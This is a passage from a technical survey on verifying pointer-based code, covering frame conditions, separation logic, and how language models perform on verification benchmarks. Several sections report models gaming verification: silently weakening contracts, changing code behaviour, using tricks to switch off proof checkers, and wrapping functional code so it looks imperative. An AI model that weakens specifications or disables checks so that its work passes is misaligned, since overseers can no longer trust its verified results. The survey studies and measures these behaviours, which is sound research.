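The `@` turns the vector into a mathematical sequence. According to the *Mutable references* chapter of the Verus guide, Verus once allowed a plain `*x` in a postcondition, where it meant the updated value. Programmers must now write `old` or `final`. This prevents misreadings, but a programmer can still use `final` throughout, as above. This contract even permits changes to the vector's length, so a function body could cut [3, 5] down to [3] and return 3.

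The simplest fix is to change the parameter's type to `&Vec<i64>`. Verus' *Mutation, references, and borrowing* explains that the verifier treats such a read-only reference like the value itself, so the specification has only one set of contents to describe. If the function must keep its `&mut`, the fix is to add the postcondition `final(v)@ == old(v)@`.

### A list function that frees the list

Read-only functions are the easy case, since they need no permission to write. `append_tail`, the C function that Fan and colleagues use to illustrate the annotation burden in VeriFast, has to write. It is meant to add a node with the value `val` at the end of a linked list:

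```
node append_tail(node head, int val)
//@ requires llist(head);
//@ ensures  llist(result);
```

The predicate `llist(x)` is defined like `list(x)` in the previous section, so it owns every node of an acyclic list that ends in null. For each node, it also owns a `malloc_block` token, which shows that `malloc` allocated the node. VeriFast uses this token to detect memory leaks. Code that holds both the token and the node's fields may free the node.

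The following body is an invented counterexample, not one from Fan and colleagues' study. It ignores `val` altogether:

```
while (head != 0) {
  node next = head->next;
  free(head);
  head = next;
}
return 0;
```

The loop invariant is `llist(head)`, which the precondition establishes. On each pass `head` is not null, so the verifier can unfold the predicate into one node and the list after it. Reading `head->next` is allowed because the function owns that field. The call to `free` uses up the node's fields and its token, and leaves `llist(next)`. The assignment to `head` then restores the invariant. When `head` is null, the loop stops and the function owns nothing more. It returns 0, the null pointer, and `llist(0)` is true by definition.

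A program that appends 7 to the list 3, 5 gets an empty list instead of 3, 5, 7. The proof is still sound for the properties that the contract states. The body never touches memory it doesn't own, never frees a node twice and leaks nothing. A verified caller can't access the freed nodes either, because it gave up ownership of them when it made the call. An ordinary C caller that kept a second pointer into the list has no such protection. The leak check also rules out the less destructive mistake of returning null immediately, since the function would then still own nodes that it doesn't return.

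No write set could repair this contract on its own. To append to a non-empty list, the function must change the last node's link, and someone has to specify what the list should contain afterward. The usual way is to give the predicate a second argument for the sequence of values:

```
requires llist(head, ?vs);
ensures  llist(result, append(vs, cons(val, nil)));
```

`cons(val, nil)` is the one-element list containing `val`. For the call above, the result must now contain 3, 5, 7, so an empty list no longer satisfies the contract. The function may still free all the old nodes and build new ones with the right values. This is harmless as long as callers rely only on what the predicate states about the list. A program that keeps a pointer to the last node, to make appending faster, would need a contract that also specifies the nodes' addresses.

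### A correct write set and a wrong sum

Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, describe a gap that remains even when the write set is exactly right. Their function reads two 16-bit numbers from a buffer and stores the sum at the address `eaten`:

```
parse_value(buf, len, eaten):
  if len is below 2 or either pointer is null, return -1
  *eaten = buf[0]
  *eaten = *eaten + buf[1]     (modulo 2^16)
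  return 0
```

A language model prompted with the C code produced a contract that requires `len` to be positive and `buf` to be non-null, and guarantees a return value of 0 or −1. Frama-C fully proved the contract. The precondition is stricter than necessary, since the function also handles an empty or null buffer. The contract also doesn't mention the sum.

Preguss, a system that combines a language model with program analysis to generate ACSL contracts, did better. Its contract requires usable pointers and limits writes with `assigns *eaten`. The proof is again complete. Now let a caller store 3 and 5 in `buf` and pass the address of `buf[1]` as `eaten`:

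| Step | buf[0] | buf[1], which is also `*eaten` |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the call | 3 | 5 |
| After `*eaten = buf[0]` | 3 | 3 |
| After adding `buf[1]` | 3 | 6 |

The intended sum was 8, but the first write overwrote the 5 before the function read it. The call satisfies the precondition, and the function changes only `*eaten`, as specified. The clause `assigns *eaten` protects the buffer only if `eaten` points outside it, a condition that a reader might miss.

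Zhou and colleagues' repair consists of two clauses:

```
requires \separated(buf + (0..len-1), eaten);
assigns  *eaten \from buf[0..len-1], len;
```

The `\separated` clause forbids the overlapping call. The `\from` part allows the new value to depend only on the buffer and its length, but it wouldn't have caught the error by itself, because the 6 also comes entirely from the buffer. Neither clause requires the function to add anything, so a body that stores the product of the two numbers still passes.

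A full postcondition, requiring that on success `*eaten` equal the sum of the two original values modulo 2¹⁶, would have exposed the overlap. Without the separation clause, the proof would have to cover the case where the pointers overlap, and it would fail. The programmer could then add `\separated`, or change the code to compute the sum in a local variable before writing anything, so that even the overlapping call yields 8.

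Separation logic and safe Rust both rule out the overlap. A precondition that joins the buffer and the cell at `eaten` with the separating conjunction is false for this call, and Rust's compiler rejects the call under its rule for mutable references. Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues (2026), in *VerusBelt*, call that rule "aliasing XOR mutability", meaning that data can be aliased or mutable but not both. Astrauskas, Müller and colleagues list unexpected side effects through aliased references among the problems that well-typed Rust programs don't have. Rust's types still allow the erased array, which is a side effect through a single reference.

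### Kinds of gaps

These examples fall into different classes, and so do their remedies. The table adds two classes that the examples haven't covered.

| Gap | Code that can pass | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or broad write set | A getter that resets its counter | Allow writes only where the function needs them |
| Owned memory with an unconstrained final value | An append function that frees the list | Relate the final contents to the initial ones |
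| Missing separation of arguments | A parser that overwrites its own input | Require disjoint memory, or make the code tolerate overlap |
| Missing data dependence | A parser that copies a secret key into its output | Limit the inputs that may influence the value, or specify the value exactly |
| Effect outside the model | A maximum function that sends the array over a network | Represent the outside world as memory in the library's contract |

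Code with an unwanted side effect can pass verification if its contract doesn't specify which memory the code may change. The short contract for `swap` in Baudin and colleagues' manual doesn't specify this, so a `swap` that also set a global variable to 0 would satisfy it. If the contract included `assigns *a, *b`, that version would fail verification.

A function may write only to permitted locations but fill one with data from the wrong source. With `assigns *eaten` and no further condition, `parse_value` could store part of an encryption key from a global variable there. A `\from` clause forbids this by restricting which data the written value may depend on. It also covers indirect influence. If a function writes one of two constants depending on a flag, the output depends on the flag even though the flag never appears on the right of an assignment. However, Baudin and colleagues state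 that Frama-C's WP plug-in doesn't prove `\from` clauses, so WP can report a contract as fully proved even when its `\from` clause is wrong. Zhou and colleagues used a second plug-in, Eva, to check the dependences.

Input and output pose a different problem, because a frame condition covers only the memory that the verifier models. Sending a message or deleting a file changes no variable in the program. Library authors can bring such effects into the model by treating them as writes. A Frama-C (2014) mailing-list post discusses a contract for `fseek`, the C function that moves the reading position in a file. The contract lists `*stream` in its `assigns` clause, so a function that calls `fseek` on a caller's stream can't have the frame `assigns \nothing`. This works only if the library's contract includes the effect. If a C function has no body and no `assigns` clause, WP has Frama-C generate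 the clause from the function's parameters and result type, with a warning that this is unsafe. For a logging function that takes a single integer, these provide very little information about its effects.

### Frame gaps and weak postconditions

Some contracts are too permissive for reasons unrelated to framing. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a Dafny method that should return all elements common to two arrays. Its postcondition requires only that every element of the result be in both arrays. If someone deletes the `if` block that adds elements, the method always returns an empty list, and Dafny still accepts it. The method doesn't modify the arrays, so no frame condition could catch the error. The contract must also require that every common element be in the result, and the proof then needs another loop invariant.

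One can tell a weak postcondition from a frame gap by asking whether the bad code would still pass if the contract described the intended output perfectly. For Amaral and colleagues' method it would fail, so the flaw is an ordinary weak postcondition. The maximum function could still erase the array even if its contract said "the result is the largest of the original elements", so that flaw is a frame gap. CN's contract has both flaws. It never requires the result to be an element of the array, so a function that always returned the largest unsigned integer would pass, whether or not it erased anything.

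Memory that a function is supposed to change is a borderline case between a weak postcondition and a frame gap. Prevosto describes a function that should put the smaller of two values behind p and the larger behind q, with the postcondition `*p <= *q`. Setting both values to 0 satisfies it. Since both locations are outputs, this is best seen as a weak postcondition, and the repair is to require that the final values be the original ones, either in place or exchanged. With `append_tail`, the new node is output and the old values are supposed to survive, so its contract has both a weak postcondition and a frame gap. The distinction matters when reviewing AI-written code, because a reviewer who compares only return values with the requirement can find weak postconditions but will miss frame gaps.

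### What tighter frames cost

Not every contract should have the narrowest possible frame. A narrow frame doesn't guarantee the right values, as the `append_tail` and `parse_value` examples show, and it makes the verifier reject some correct code.

An old trick for searching an array is to save the last element, write the sought value in its place, and search without checking for the end of the array at every step. The function then restores the element, so its caller sees no change. With an empty write set, this function violates the writes semantics that Diffblue documents for CBMC, while ACSL's modifies semantics would permit the temporary write. But Baudin and colleagues explain that WP proves an `assigns` clause by checking that every write falls inside the listed set, which is sufficient but not necessary for the clause to hold. They work around this by listing more locations and adding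 the missing equalities to the postcondition. For the search function, the contract would allow writes to the last element and state that its final value equals its old one.

Of the two repairs for the maximum function, removing write permission is simpler and harder to get wrong. Requiring the contents to be the same before and after the call lets the implementation work in place, provided it restores them before returning.

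Caching is harder to accommodate because the change is meant to last. Suppose a collection stores its maximum in a field after computing it once, so that later calls are fast. An empty write set forbids this optimisation, but one containing only the cache field allows it and still protects the elements. The contract must then also require that a valid cache hold the true maximum. Otherwise, a function could return the right answer but store a wrong one for the next call.

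Separation clauses can also be too strict. A sorting routine may call `swap` with two equal pointers, which works, but a `\separated` clause would forbid the call. Zhou and colleagues designed their tool to require separation only where overlap could affect a value the caller sees. Even so, their repaired contract for `parse_value` is stricter than the code needs, because it requires `eaten` to be separate from the whole buffer when the function reads only the first two cells. With a buffer of ten numbers, storing the sum in the sixth cell would give the right result, but the contract forbids it.

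Verification can fail even when the frame is correct, because a needed fact is missing from another contract. In an example from Dafny's documentation, a `Main` method creates an object that contains an array and calls a method to fill it. Dafny reports an error because the call modifies something `Main` may not change. The write is harmless because the array is new, but the proof of `Main` can't use the array's newness until the constructor's contract specifies that the array is newly allocated. `Main` can't list the array in its own `modifies` clause, because the array doesn't exist when `Main` starts.

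WP also loses some precision when a function's ACSL contract has a separate write set for each case, because it handles calls to the function with a single approximation that covers all the cases. According to Baudin and colleagues, this can leave true properties of the caller unproved.

The 2014 mailing-list post gives a more basic reason not to always demand the tightest frame. The `assigns *stream` clause in the contract for `fseek` is broader than the code requires, because `fseek` never changes the whole stream structure. A proposed warning would have flagged the clause, but the post calls such a warning counter-productive because specifications are by nature abstractions of implementations. If a library's contract listed exactly the fields its current version writes, it would have to change whenever a new version wrote another field, and proofs about the programs that call the library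 could then fail.

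## Can models write heap code that meets a specification written by people?

People can decide how strict a contract should be and fix it, then have a language model write both the code and the proof. This prevents the model from weakening the contract to make the task easier. Most published evidence for this approach concerns functions that compute a value without changing any state. The best evidence on pointers comes from SynVer, a system for C.

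### SynVer

In *Towards Automated Verification of LLM-Synthesized C Programs*, Mukherjee and Delaware (2024) proposed SynVer, a way to produce C functions together with machine-checked proofs. The results below come from the October 2025 version, which they wrote with Lu.

A person supplies a precondition and postcondition in separation logic, the function's signature, an English description and a few sample inputs and outputs. GPT-5 mini then writes the function. It must use recursion instead of loops and may not invent helper functions, because nobody has written the invariant a loop would need or the contract a helper would need.

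Appending one list to another shows what recursion saves:

```
append(h1, h2):
  if h1 == NULL, return h2
  h1->next = append(h1->next, h2)
  return h1
```

If `append` is written with a loop, the invariant has to describe the nodes already passed, the current node and the remaining nodes as separate pieces of heap. The recursive version needs no invariant, because the contract of `append` also covers the inner call, which works on a list one node shorter. The frame rule lets the proof conclude that this call leaves the first node unchanged.

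A symbolic procedure, SepAuto, then works through the function in VST. Where it gets stuck, GPT-5 mini is given the open goal and suggests proof steps, which Rocq tries. SynVer discards a step that causes an error, changes nothing, leads back to an earlier goal or more than doubles the goal's size. It stops after 50 exchanges with the model. Bad suggestions waste time, but they can't produce a false proof because Rocq checks every step that SynVer keeps.

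SynVer fully verified 34 of 48 tasks, including 21 of the 24 heap tasks. Mukherjee and Delaware also tried two alternatives that use no language model for the proof. One was a stronger version of SepAuto that took a verification expert about 100 hours to build. They ran it on the programs SynVer had generated. The other was SuSLik, an older synthesizer that derives a program from its separation-logic contract by applying fixed rules.

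| Tasks | Number | SynVer | Expert-built proof automation | SuSLik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, characters and arrays | 19 | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| Heap | 24 | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Calls to other specified functions | 5 | 2 | 2 | Not supported |

On the heap tasks, which come from the test suite of a related synthesizer, the language model did about as well as the older methods, although SuSLik worked from slightly weaker contracts for insertion and deletion. SynVer's advantage is that it handles a wider range of tasks. SuSLik can't handle function calls and often fails when a task depends on arithmetic or logic.

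The tasks are small, and the generated programs average 10 lines. Of the 21 verified heap programs, twelve work on linked lists, four work on binary search trees, and five only swap or assign values through pointers. GPT-5 mini has probably seen these textbook functions in training, which Mukherjee and Delaware give as the reason every program was right at the first attempt. For any other data structure, people would first have to write a definition in separation logic and a set of lemmas.

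"Every program" includes the 14 that SynVer failed to verify. The researchers inspected these by hand and found them all correct. The proofs failed because the model kept suggesting useless steps, got stuck in loops or chose a wrong value for a variable in the proof. Successful proofs took about seven and a half minutes on average, while failed ones took nearly two hours. SynVer took under seven minutes to verify a function that returns the smallest value in a search tree. For a function that returns the node holding that value, it ran for more than four hours without completing any of the three goals that SepAuto had left open. The second function was probably harder because returning a pointer into the middle of a tree means the contract must describe the rest of the tree separately.

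### Four programs that leaked memory

The 48 programs were correct when the model had an English description and a meaningful function name. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the prompt for the 43 tasks that don't call other specified functions and checked the resulting programs by hand.

| What the model received, besides the two restrictions | Correct, non-heap (of 19) | Correct, heap (of 24) |
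|---|---|---|
| Descriptive name | 18 | 22 |
| Descriptive name and formal contract | 19 | 24 |
| Arbitrary name and English description | 19 | 24 |
| Arbitrary name and formal contract | 19 | 20 |

GPT-5 mini got four heap programs wrong when given only the formal contract. Three of them, `listAdd1` (which adds 1 to every value), `listAppend`, and `listDelEnd` (which removes the last node), copied the input list when the contract called for reusing it. The fourth, `bstFree`, was supposed to free a search tree but only returned null.

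VST would reject all four for the same reason. Take a contract for `append` in which `list(x, A)` owns a list at x with the values A:

```
{ list(h1, A) * list(h2, B) }  append(h1, h2)  { list(result, A + B) }
```

Let A be [1, 2] and B be [3], and suppose the function copies the first list and links the copy to the second. The result correctly contains 1, 2, 3. But at the end the function also still owns the two original nodes, so the verifier has to prove

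list(h1, A) * list(result, A + B) ⇒ list(result, A + B).

This is false because a separation-logic assertion describes a piece of heap exactly, and the left side describes five nodes while the right side describes three. For `bstFree`, the whole tree is left over, so the verifier would have to prove that a tree is the same as an empty heap.

In each of the four errors, a function fails to reuse or free old memory. This is the reverse of the frame gaps in the previous section, where a function changed old memory that it should have left alone. A write set can't catch these errors, because the copying functions can do their work by writing only to new memory, and `bstFree` writes nothing. The code would also pass a test that checks only the returned values, and it could be proved correct in the variant of separation logic for garbage-collected languages, which allows a heap to contain extra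 cells. Allowing them is reasonable for `append` in such a language, because the collector will reclaim the old nodes, but in C those nodes are leaked.

If the model had copied the list and then freed the original, VST would accept the program, because the contract doesn't fix the nodes' addresses.

GPT-5 mini seems to have interpreted the formulas as statements about contents, without accounting for what they imply about ownership. It is a small model from 2025, and current models may well interpret them better. Even so, including an English description is an easy safeguard.

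### The vericoding benchmark

The most often quoted success rates come from Bursuc and colleagues' September 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. In these figures, a task counts as solved if at least one of nine models solved it, and individual models did considerably worse.

| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
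| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Each model had five attempts on most tasks. It could not edit the specification, and a script rejected known tricks for switching off the proof checker.

The benchmark seems to contain few functions that change memory, which seriously limits what these figures show about heap code. Bursuc and colleagues don't break the tasks down this way, but more than half of the specifications are in Lean, where a function normally computes a new value and leaves its arguments unchanged. About three quarters of the Dafny tasks in the experiments come from programming puzzles, the documentation of the numerical library NumPy and similar sources, which mostly relate an input to an output. The example that the researchers print in all three languages is a function that adds two binary numbers. The Dafny version receives them as immutable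 sequences and the Verus version through shared references, so neither could change its input even if the contract allowed it.

The tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of existing Dafny programs, are the most likely to involve methods that change arrays or objects. At least one model solved 72% of these tasks in Dafny and 35% of their translations in Verus. Each figure is below the average for its language, but other features of the tasks could explain that.

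Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether an English description helps, using 157 tasks from the Verina benchmark, and found no significant difference. This seems to contradict SynVer's prompt experiment, but SynVer's researchers counted correct programs, while Bursuc and colleagues counted completed proofs. In their experience, models write the code easily but struggle with the proof, and a description of the code's purpose helps little with that.

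*AlgoVeri* (2026) is a harder test. It contains 77 classical algorithms, some of which operate on data structures, with matching contracts in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the problems in Dafny.

### WybeCoder and a missing frame condition

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, March 2026) is closer to ordinary programming. It had models write code with loops, mutable variables and arrays in Velvet, a verification framework inside Lean. The model writes the function and its loop invariants. An SMT solver proves as many of the proof obligations as it can, and the model writes Lean proofs for the rest. If the model concludes that an obligation can't be proved, it may change the code or the invariants and start again.

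The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 74% of the 189 tasks in the Verina benchmark and 62% of those in the Clever benchmark. For 12 of the Verina tasks counted as solved, the model proved that no program could meet the specification, so it produced verified programs for about 68% of the 189.

An earlier run, in which GPT-5 reached 75% on Verina, had to be discounted because many of its programs were functional code in a thin imperative wrapper, with a library function doing the work. Once a second model checked that the solutions were properly imperative, the rate fell to 52%. Even with this check, models either rarely solved tasks that required a lot of array mutation or solved them by building a new array instead of moving elements within the old one.

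Velvet has no pointers that can alias. A function takes an array as a value and returns another, so it can't corrupt memory its caller didn't pass to it. But the frame problem remains within the array, as the heapsort experiment showed.

Heapsort keeps the first part of an array as a heap, with the largest element first. At each step it swaps that element to the end of the heap, shrinks the heap by one and calls `heapify` to restore the order. The part of the array behind the heap is already sorted and must stay as it is. Gloeckle and colleagues specified `heapify` and two other functions by hand, with some help from a model. Their contract for `heapify` required the result to be a rearrangement of the input whose first part is again a heap, but it did not require the sorted part to stay unchanged.

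Suppose the array is [1, 3, 7, 9] and the heap consists of the first two elements. `heapify` should return [3, 1, 7, 9]. The original contract also allows [3, 1, 9, 7], because it is a rearrangement of the same numbers and begins with a valid heap. The verifier uses only this contract when it checks the call in the main function, so it can't prove that 7 and 9 are still in order afterward.

The model got around this by adding a selection sort to the main function, with a comment that `heapify` might disturb elements outside the heap. The proof succeeded and the program sorted every array, but by the kind of slow method that heapsort is meant to avoid. The extra sort was unnecessary because the model's `heapify` never touched the sorted part. The researchers noticed the extra sort only when a person read the output.

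The corrected contract contains this frame condition, where n is the size of the heap:

for every index k with n ≤ k < length: after[k] = before[k].

With it, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a normal heapsort and proved all three functions correct, in about 2,000 lines of Lean. The run used 357 model agents. The quicksort and mergesort attempts each failed on the algorithm's hardest subroutine.

The corrected frame could still be tighter. `heapify` takes a starting index i, and the contract lets it rearrange the elements before i. This is harmless in heapsort, which only needs those elements to stay somewhere in the array, but another caller might rely on their positions.

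In the previous section, a missing frame condition allowed a function to change data it should have left alone. In heapsort, the called function made no such changes, but its contract didn't rule them out, so the caller did redundant work. A person might have inferred from the failed proof that the contract was incomplete, but the model treated the contract as given and wrote code that satisfied it. Gloeckle and colleagues conclude that as models get better at proofs, writing and reviewing specifications becomes the bottleneck.

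### Results from newer models

All these rates are already out of date. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026) announced that its coding agent Aleph had solved all of Verina. WybeCoder's best result on Verina two months earlier was 74%, though the comparison favors Aleph because Verina in its original form accepts functional programs. Small models have become useful too. A forum post, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, reports translating 26 of the Dafny tasks into SPARK, a verifiable subset of Ada. An open model with 30 billion parameters solved 25 of them on a desktop computer.

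No one seems to have published a success rate yet for late-2026 models on heap code with a fixed specification. The nearest result concerns code that already existed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, a team at Google DeepMind used agents running Gemini 4 Carbon to verify the compiled encryption library of the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote 5.3 million lines of Lean to show that the machine instructions behave as specified. Compiled code works directly on registers and memory, without Rust's types or Velvet's array values, so the proof had to deal with memory at the lowest level. People and agents drafted the specifications together, so the division of labour differed from SynVer's. Even so, given this result, proofs about ten-line list functions are probably no longer a serious obstacle.

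### What a success rate measures

SynVer's 71% rate measures how often the system could prove its programs correct. All 48 programs were correct, including those it could not prove. Gloeckle and colleagues found a similar gap with WybeCoder. With more attempts, the share of tasks on which its programs passed their tests approached 100%, while the share with a finished proof rose much more slowly.

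A low success rate therefore mainly raises costs. If each attempt has a one in five chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A program accepted on the tenth attempt meets its contract just as surely as one accepted on the first. Attempts are also cheap. Bursuc and colleagues spent about $25,000 on model access and ran 55,397 experiments, less than 50 cents each.

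Conversely, a high rate says nothing about whether the contracts were any good. Mukherjee and Delaware state as an assumption that the specification is always correct. If the contract permits a wrong program that is easier to prove than the right one, retries can even make matters worse, because the search stops at the first program that passes. (How often this happens is a question for a later section.)

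The guarantee from a successful verification also depends on the logic. VST's triples express partial correctness, which doesn't require a program to terminate. SynVer makes the model use recursion, so a function that calls itself forever could pass verification. WybeCoder requires a proof of termination.

Finally, the set-up that runs the verifier can be at fault. In the SPARK translation, a submission was once counted as a success although the prover had generated no checks for it. The test script now rejects such cases.

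## Can models write the annotations and proofs that heap verifiers need?

SynVer avoided the hardest part of a heap proof by forbidding loops. Most existing C code has loops, and verifying it requires annotations that the programmer never had to think about. `append_tail`, the list function from the earlier sections, needs 34 lines of annotations for 16 lines of code. Most experiments on this problem therefore keep the code unchanged and ask a model to write everything else the verifier needs.

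### What the 34 lines do

`append_tail` walks to the last node of a list and links a new node to it. Fan and colleagues define the list predicate for this function using `lseg`, a more general predicate for part of a list. `lseg(a, b)` represents ownership of the nodes from `a` up to but not including `b`, or of nothing if `a` equals `b`. A whole list is `lseg(head, 0)`.

The definition is recursive, like that of `list` earlier, and has no fixed depth, so VeriFast can expand it automatically only in simple cases. In other cases, the proof needs an `open` annotation, which replaces the predicate with its definition for one node, or a `close`, which does the reverse. An `open` has to expose `head->next` before the code may read it, and a `close` at the end has to fold the nodes back into `llist(head)`. Without that `close`, the proof can fail even though the function owns the right nodes.

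The loop invariant has to say who owns every node of the list at every step:

lseg(head, curr) * node(curr, next) * lseg(next, 0)

Here `node(curr, next)` is shorthand for owning the current node, whose link leads to `next`. In the list 3, 5, 8, with `curr` at 5, the first segment owns 3 and the last owns 8. When the loop moves `curr` to 8, the invariant requires the first segment to own both 3 and 5, but the proof still has 5 as a separate node. Moving one node along the list therefore takes four annotations. One `close` creates an empty segment after 5, another wraps 5 into its own segment, a lemma joins that segment to the one containing 3, and an `open` exposes the node containing 8 for the next pass.

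The lemma, `lseg_merge`, states that a segment from x to y and a segment from y to z make a segment from x to z. VeriFast can't prove this automatically because the proof needs induction on the length. If the links ran in a circle and z were x, the joined segment would be `lseg(x, x)`, which is empty by definition and would own none of the nodes. So the lemma also requires ownership of the list that starts at z. Since that list occupies separate memory, z can't be one of the nodes in the first two segments.

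All this only proves that the result is an acyclic list, which is why the code from the earlier section that frees the whole list also satisfies the contract. A contract about the list's contents needs a stronger invariant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation and Validation of Memory-Aware Formal Function Specifications*, show one for a C function that reverses a list l. One pointer leads to the part already reversed, with contents l₁, and another to the remainder, with contents l₂. The invariant says that the two parts are separate and that

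l = rev(l₁) + l₂.

When a loop reverses the list [3, 5, 8], l₁ is [5, 3] and l₂ is [8] after two passes. Reversing l₁ and appending l₂ gives the original list. The loop invariant has to state this relationship, while the contract only has to say that the function returns `rev(l)`. Zhang and colleagues had models write contracts but not invariants, because an invariant must hold through every iteration and usually takes deeper reasoning to find.

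### One attempt at 303 functions

Fan and colleagues measured how well models write such annotations for VeriFast. They collected 303 functions from 60 C programs. Fifty of the programs came from VeriFast's own repository, and the other 10 were newly written so that they could not be in any model's training data. The verified versions average 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specification per program.

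Each of the 303 functions came in three forms: an English description of the intended behaviour, a formal contract, and a fuller contract with the details VeriFast needs for a complete proof, such as integer bounds and the tokens that show which memory `malloc` allocated. After pilot runs with ten models and eight kinds of prompt, the researchers chose three models and a prompt that included relevant passages from VeriFast's tutorial. VeriFast accepted 855 of the resulting 2,727 outputs (31.4%).

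| Input | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 26.1% | 36.0% | 11.9% | 24.6% |
| Formal contract | 24.1% | 38.9% | 25.4% | 29.5% |
| Fuller contract | 39.3% | 44.2% | 36.3% | 39.9% |

The success rate depended heavily on the kind of function. It was 51.2% for functions that use the heap without recursive predicates, loops or concurrency, 30.9% for functions that need recursive predicates, 12.3% for concurrent functions, and 11.4% for functions with loops. This fits the `append_tail` example, where most of the annotations are needed because of the loop.

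The researchers picked 50 functions on which the models often failed and repaired all 354 failing outputs by hand. They counted 1,652 errors, nearly five per output. In 383 cases, VeriFast couldn't parse or type-check the annotation. In another 1,167, the annotations contained no logical mistake but were not enough for VeriFast's automation. The study attributes these two groups, 94% of the errors, to gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of verifier. The other 102 were logical errors, such as an invariant too weak to imply the result.

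One example is a function that merges two priority queues. Its postcondition says that the smallest value in the result is the smaller of the two inputs' minimums. If both queues are empty, the function returns the second one. An empty queue's minimum is defined as the largest possible integer, so the postcondition holds. But that fact is inside the predicate, and VeriFast can't use it until two `open` annotations expose it. More than half of all errors (858) were failures to make a piece of the heap available where the proof needed it.

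The 94% figure makes the problem look a little more superficial than it is, because it includes 270 errors with lemmas. In one of the researchers' examples, the proof of a list function lacked a lemma for joining two segments. Knowing VeriFast's syntax doesn't help much with that, because someone has to see that the lemma is needed and then prove it by induction.

### What the models changed

The models could edit the code and the contract, so Fan and colleagues checked whether such edits had made the task easier. The models had changed the code in 246 outputs (9.0%). Of these, 143 contained compiler errors, such as invented header files, so they could not be mistaken for verified programs. Most of the rest, about 4% of all outputs, had small changes in behaviour, for example from an added or deleted `if` statement.

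The models weakened 116 contracts, all but two of them when working from English descriptions. About one in eight outputs from English descriptions had a weaker contract than the description called for, compared with 2 of 1,818 outputs when the input contained a formal contract. Writing down even an imperfect contract therefore protects well against silent weakening, although it can't fix a contract that was already too loose. The counts for English input are less certain because the researchers often disagreed about what a description meant and had to settle more than 275 conflicting judgments.

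VeriFast's acceptance rate doesn't take these changes into account. The 31.4% includes any output that passed with a weakened contract.

### What feedback changes

All three models date from 2024 and 2025, and each had a single attempt, without seeing VeriFast's error messages. The lack of feedback probably matters as much as the age of the models. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, tested the effect of feedback on 110 small Dafny programs, most of which search, transform or sort arrays and sequences. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 worked in parallel, and a script kept the better output. They succeeded on 50.9% of the programs at the first attempt and 57.3% after five independent attempts. When they could see Dafny's errors and revise their annotations, they reached 98.2% within eight rounds of repair.

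VeriFast's error messages may be less useful. Fan and colleagues expect them to help with syntax, but messages about missing heap ownership often don't identify the cause. The researchers suggest also giving the model VeriFast's record of which memory the function owns when verification fails. Turning on VeriFast's optional automation would be simpler, and would have fixed 39.4% of the errors involving `open` and `close`. With both changes, a current model would probably do far better than 31.4%, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

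*SL-VC*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests the proof step that comes after annotation. It contains 208 proof obligations from C programs, including the linked-list library of the LiteOS kernel and the arithmetic library mini-gmp. Even when the contracts and loop invariants are correct, standard solvers often fail on obligations like these, so an engineer has to prove them by hand in Rocq.

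General-purpose models and existing AI provers for Rocq struggled with these obligations too. The benchmark's creators got better results with a method called SPLIT, which deals with memory and values in separate stages. The reversal function illustrates the difference. Suppose a pass moves a node with the value v from the front of the remaining list to the front of the reversed one. The memory part of the obligation is to show that the same nodes still form two separate lists. The other part is the equation

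rev(l₁) + (v, followed by l₂) = rev(v, followed by l₁) + l₂,

which no longer mentions memory at all. SPLIT also gives the model a library of proof steps with predictable effects, so that it's easier to foresee what each step will leave to prove.

### Proofs about real systems in Rust

With feedback and a good model, verification can work on much larger code. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight systems that people had already verified in Verus, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. Each task contains a function or lemma, its contract and every definition it depends on, with an average of 498 lines of specification. The model must write the proof. It can run Verus any number of times, and a separate checker prevents it from changing the task.

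Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks. Memorizing the original proofs doesn't explain this, since it proved 93% of the 157 tasks from the operating system Atmosphere, whose code wasn't public when the researchers began testing. In one operating system project, models also completed 33 proofs that the human experts hadn't yet finished. Feedback was essential here as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 3% of tasks on the first try but 81% in the end.

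The tasks leave some of the hardest thinking to people. In 460 of them, the human proof relied on lemmas, whose statements the model normally receives and may use without proof. When Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, at an average cost of $52 per task. On the hardest project, which verifies a controller for computer clusters, its success rate was only 41%.

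These proofs depend on inductive invariants, properties that each step of the system preserves. An invariant often has to be stronger than the property one wants to prove. For example, suppose a counter starts at 0 and increases by 2 at each step, and the goal is to prove that it never equals 7. The claim that the counter is always even is an inductive invariant, and it rules out 7. The weaker claim that the counter isn't 7 is not inductive, because a counter at 5 satisfies it and then moves to 7. Finding a loop invariant for a linked list similarly requires strengthening the desired property into one that each iteration preserves.

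However, this benchmark has few loops over pointers. The human proofs average 54 lines per task, only one of which belongs to a loop invariant. Rust's ownership rules handle much of what `open` and `close` do in VeriFast. Yang and colleagues also left out the permission-based interfaces that Verus uses for unsafe data types. The 94% is strong evidence that models can prove things about systems code, but weaker evidence that they can do so for code that follows raw pointers.

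### When the model writes the contracts too

In two experiments from autumn 2025, models were asked to write contracts for several functions that have to work together. The reported success rate was 99% of functions in one experiment and less than 4% of programs in the other.

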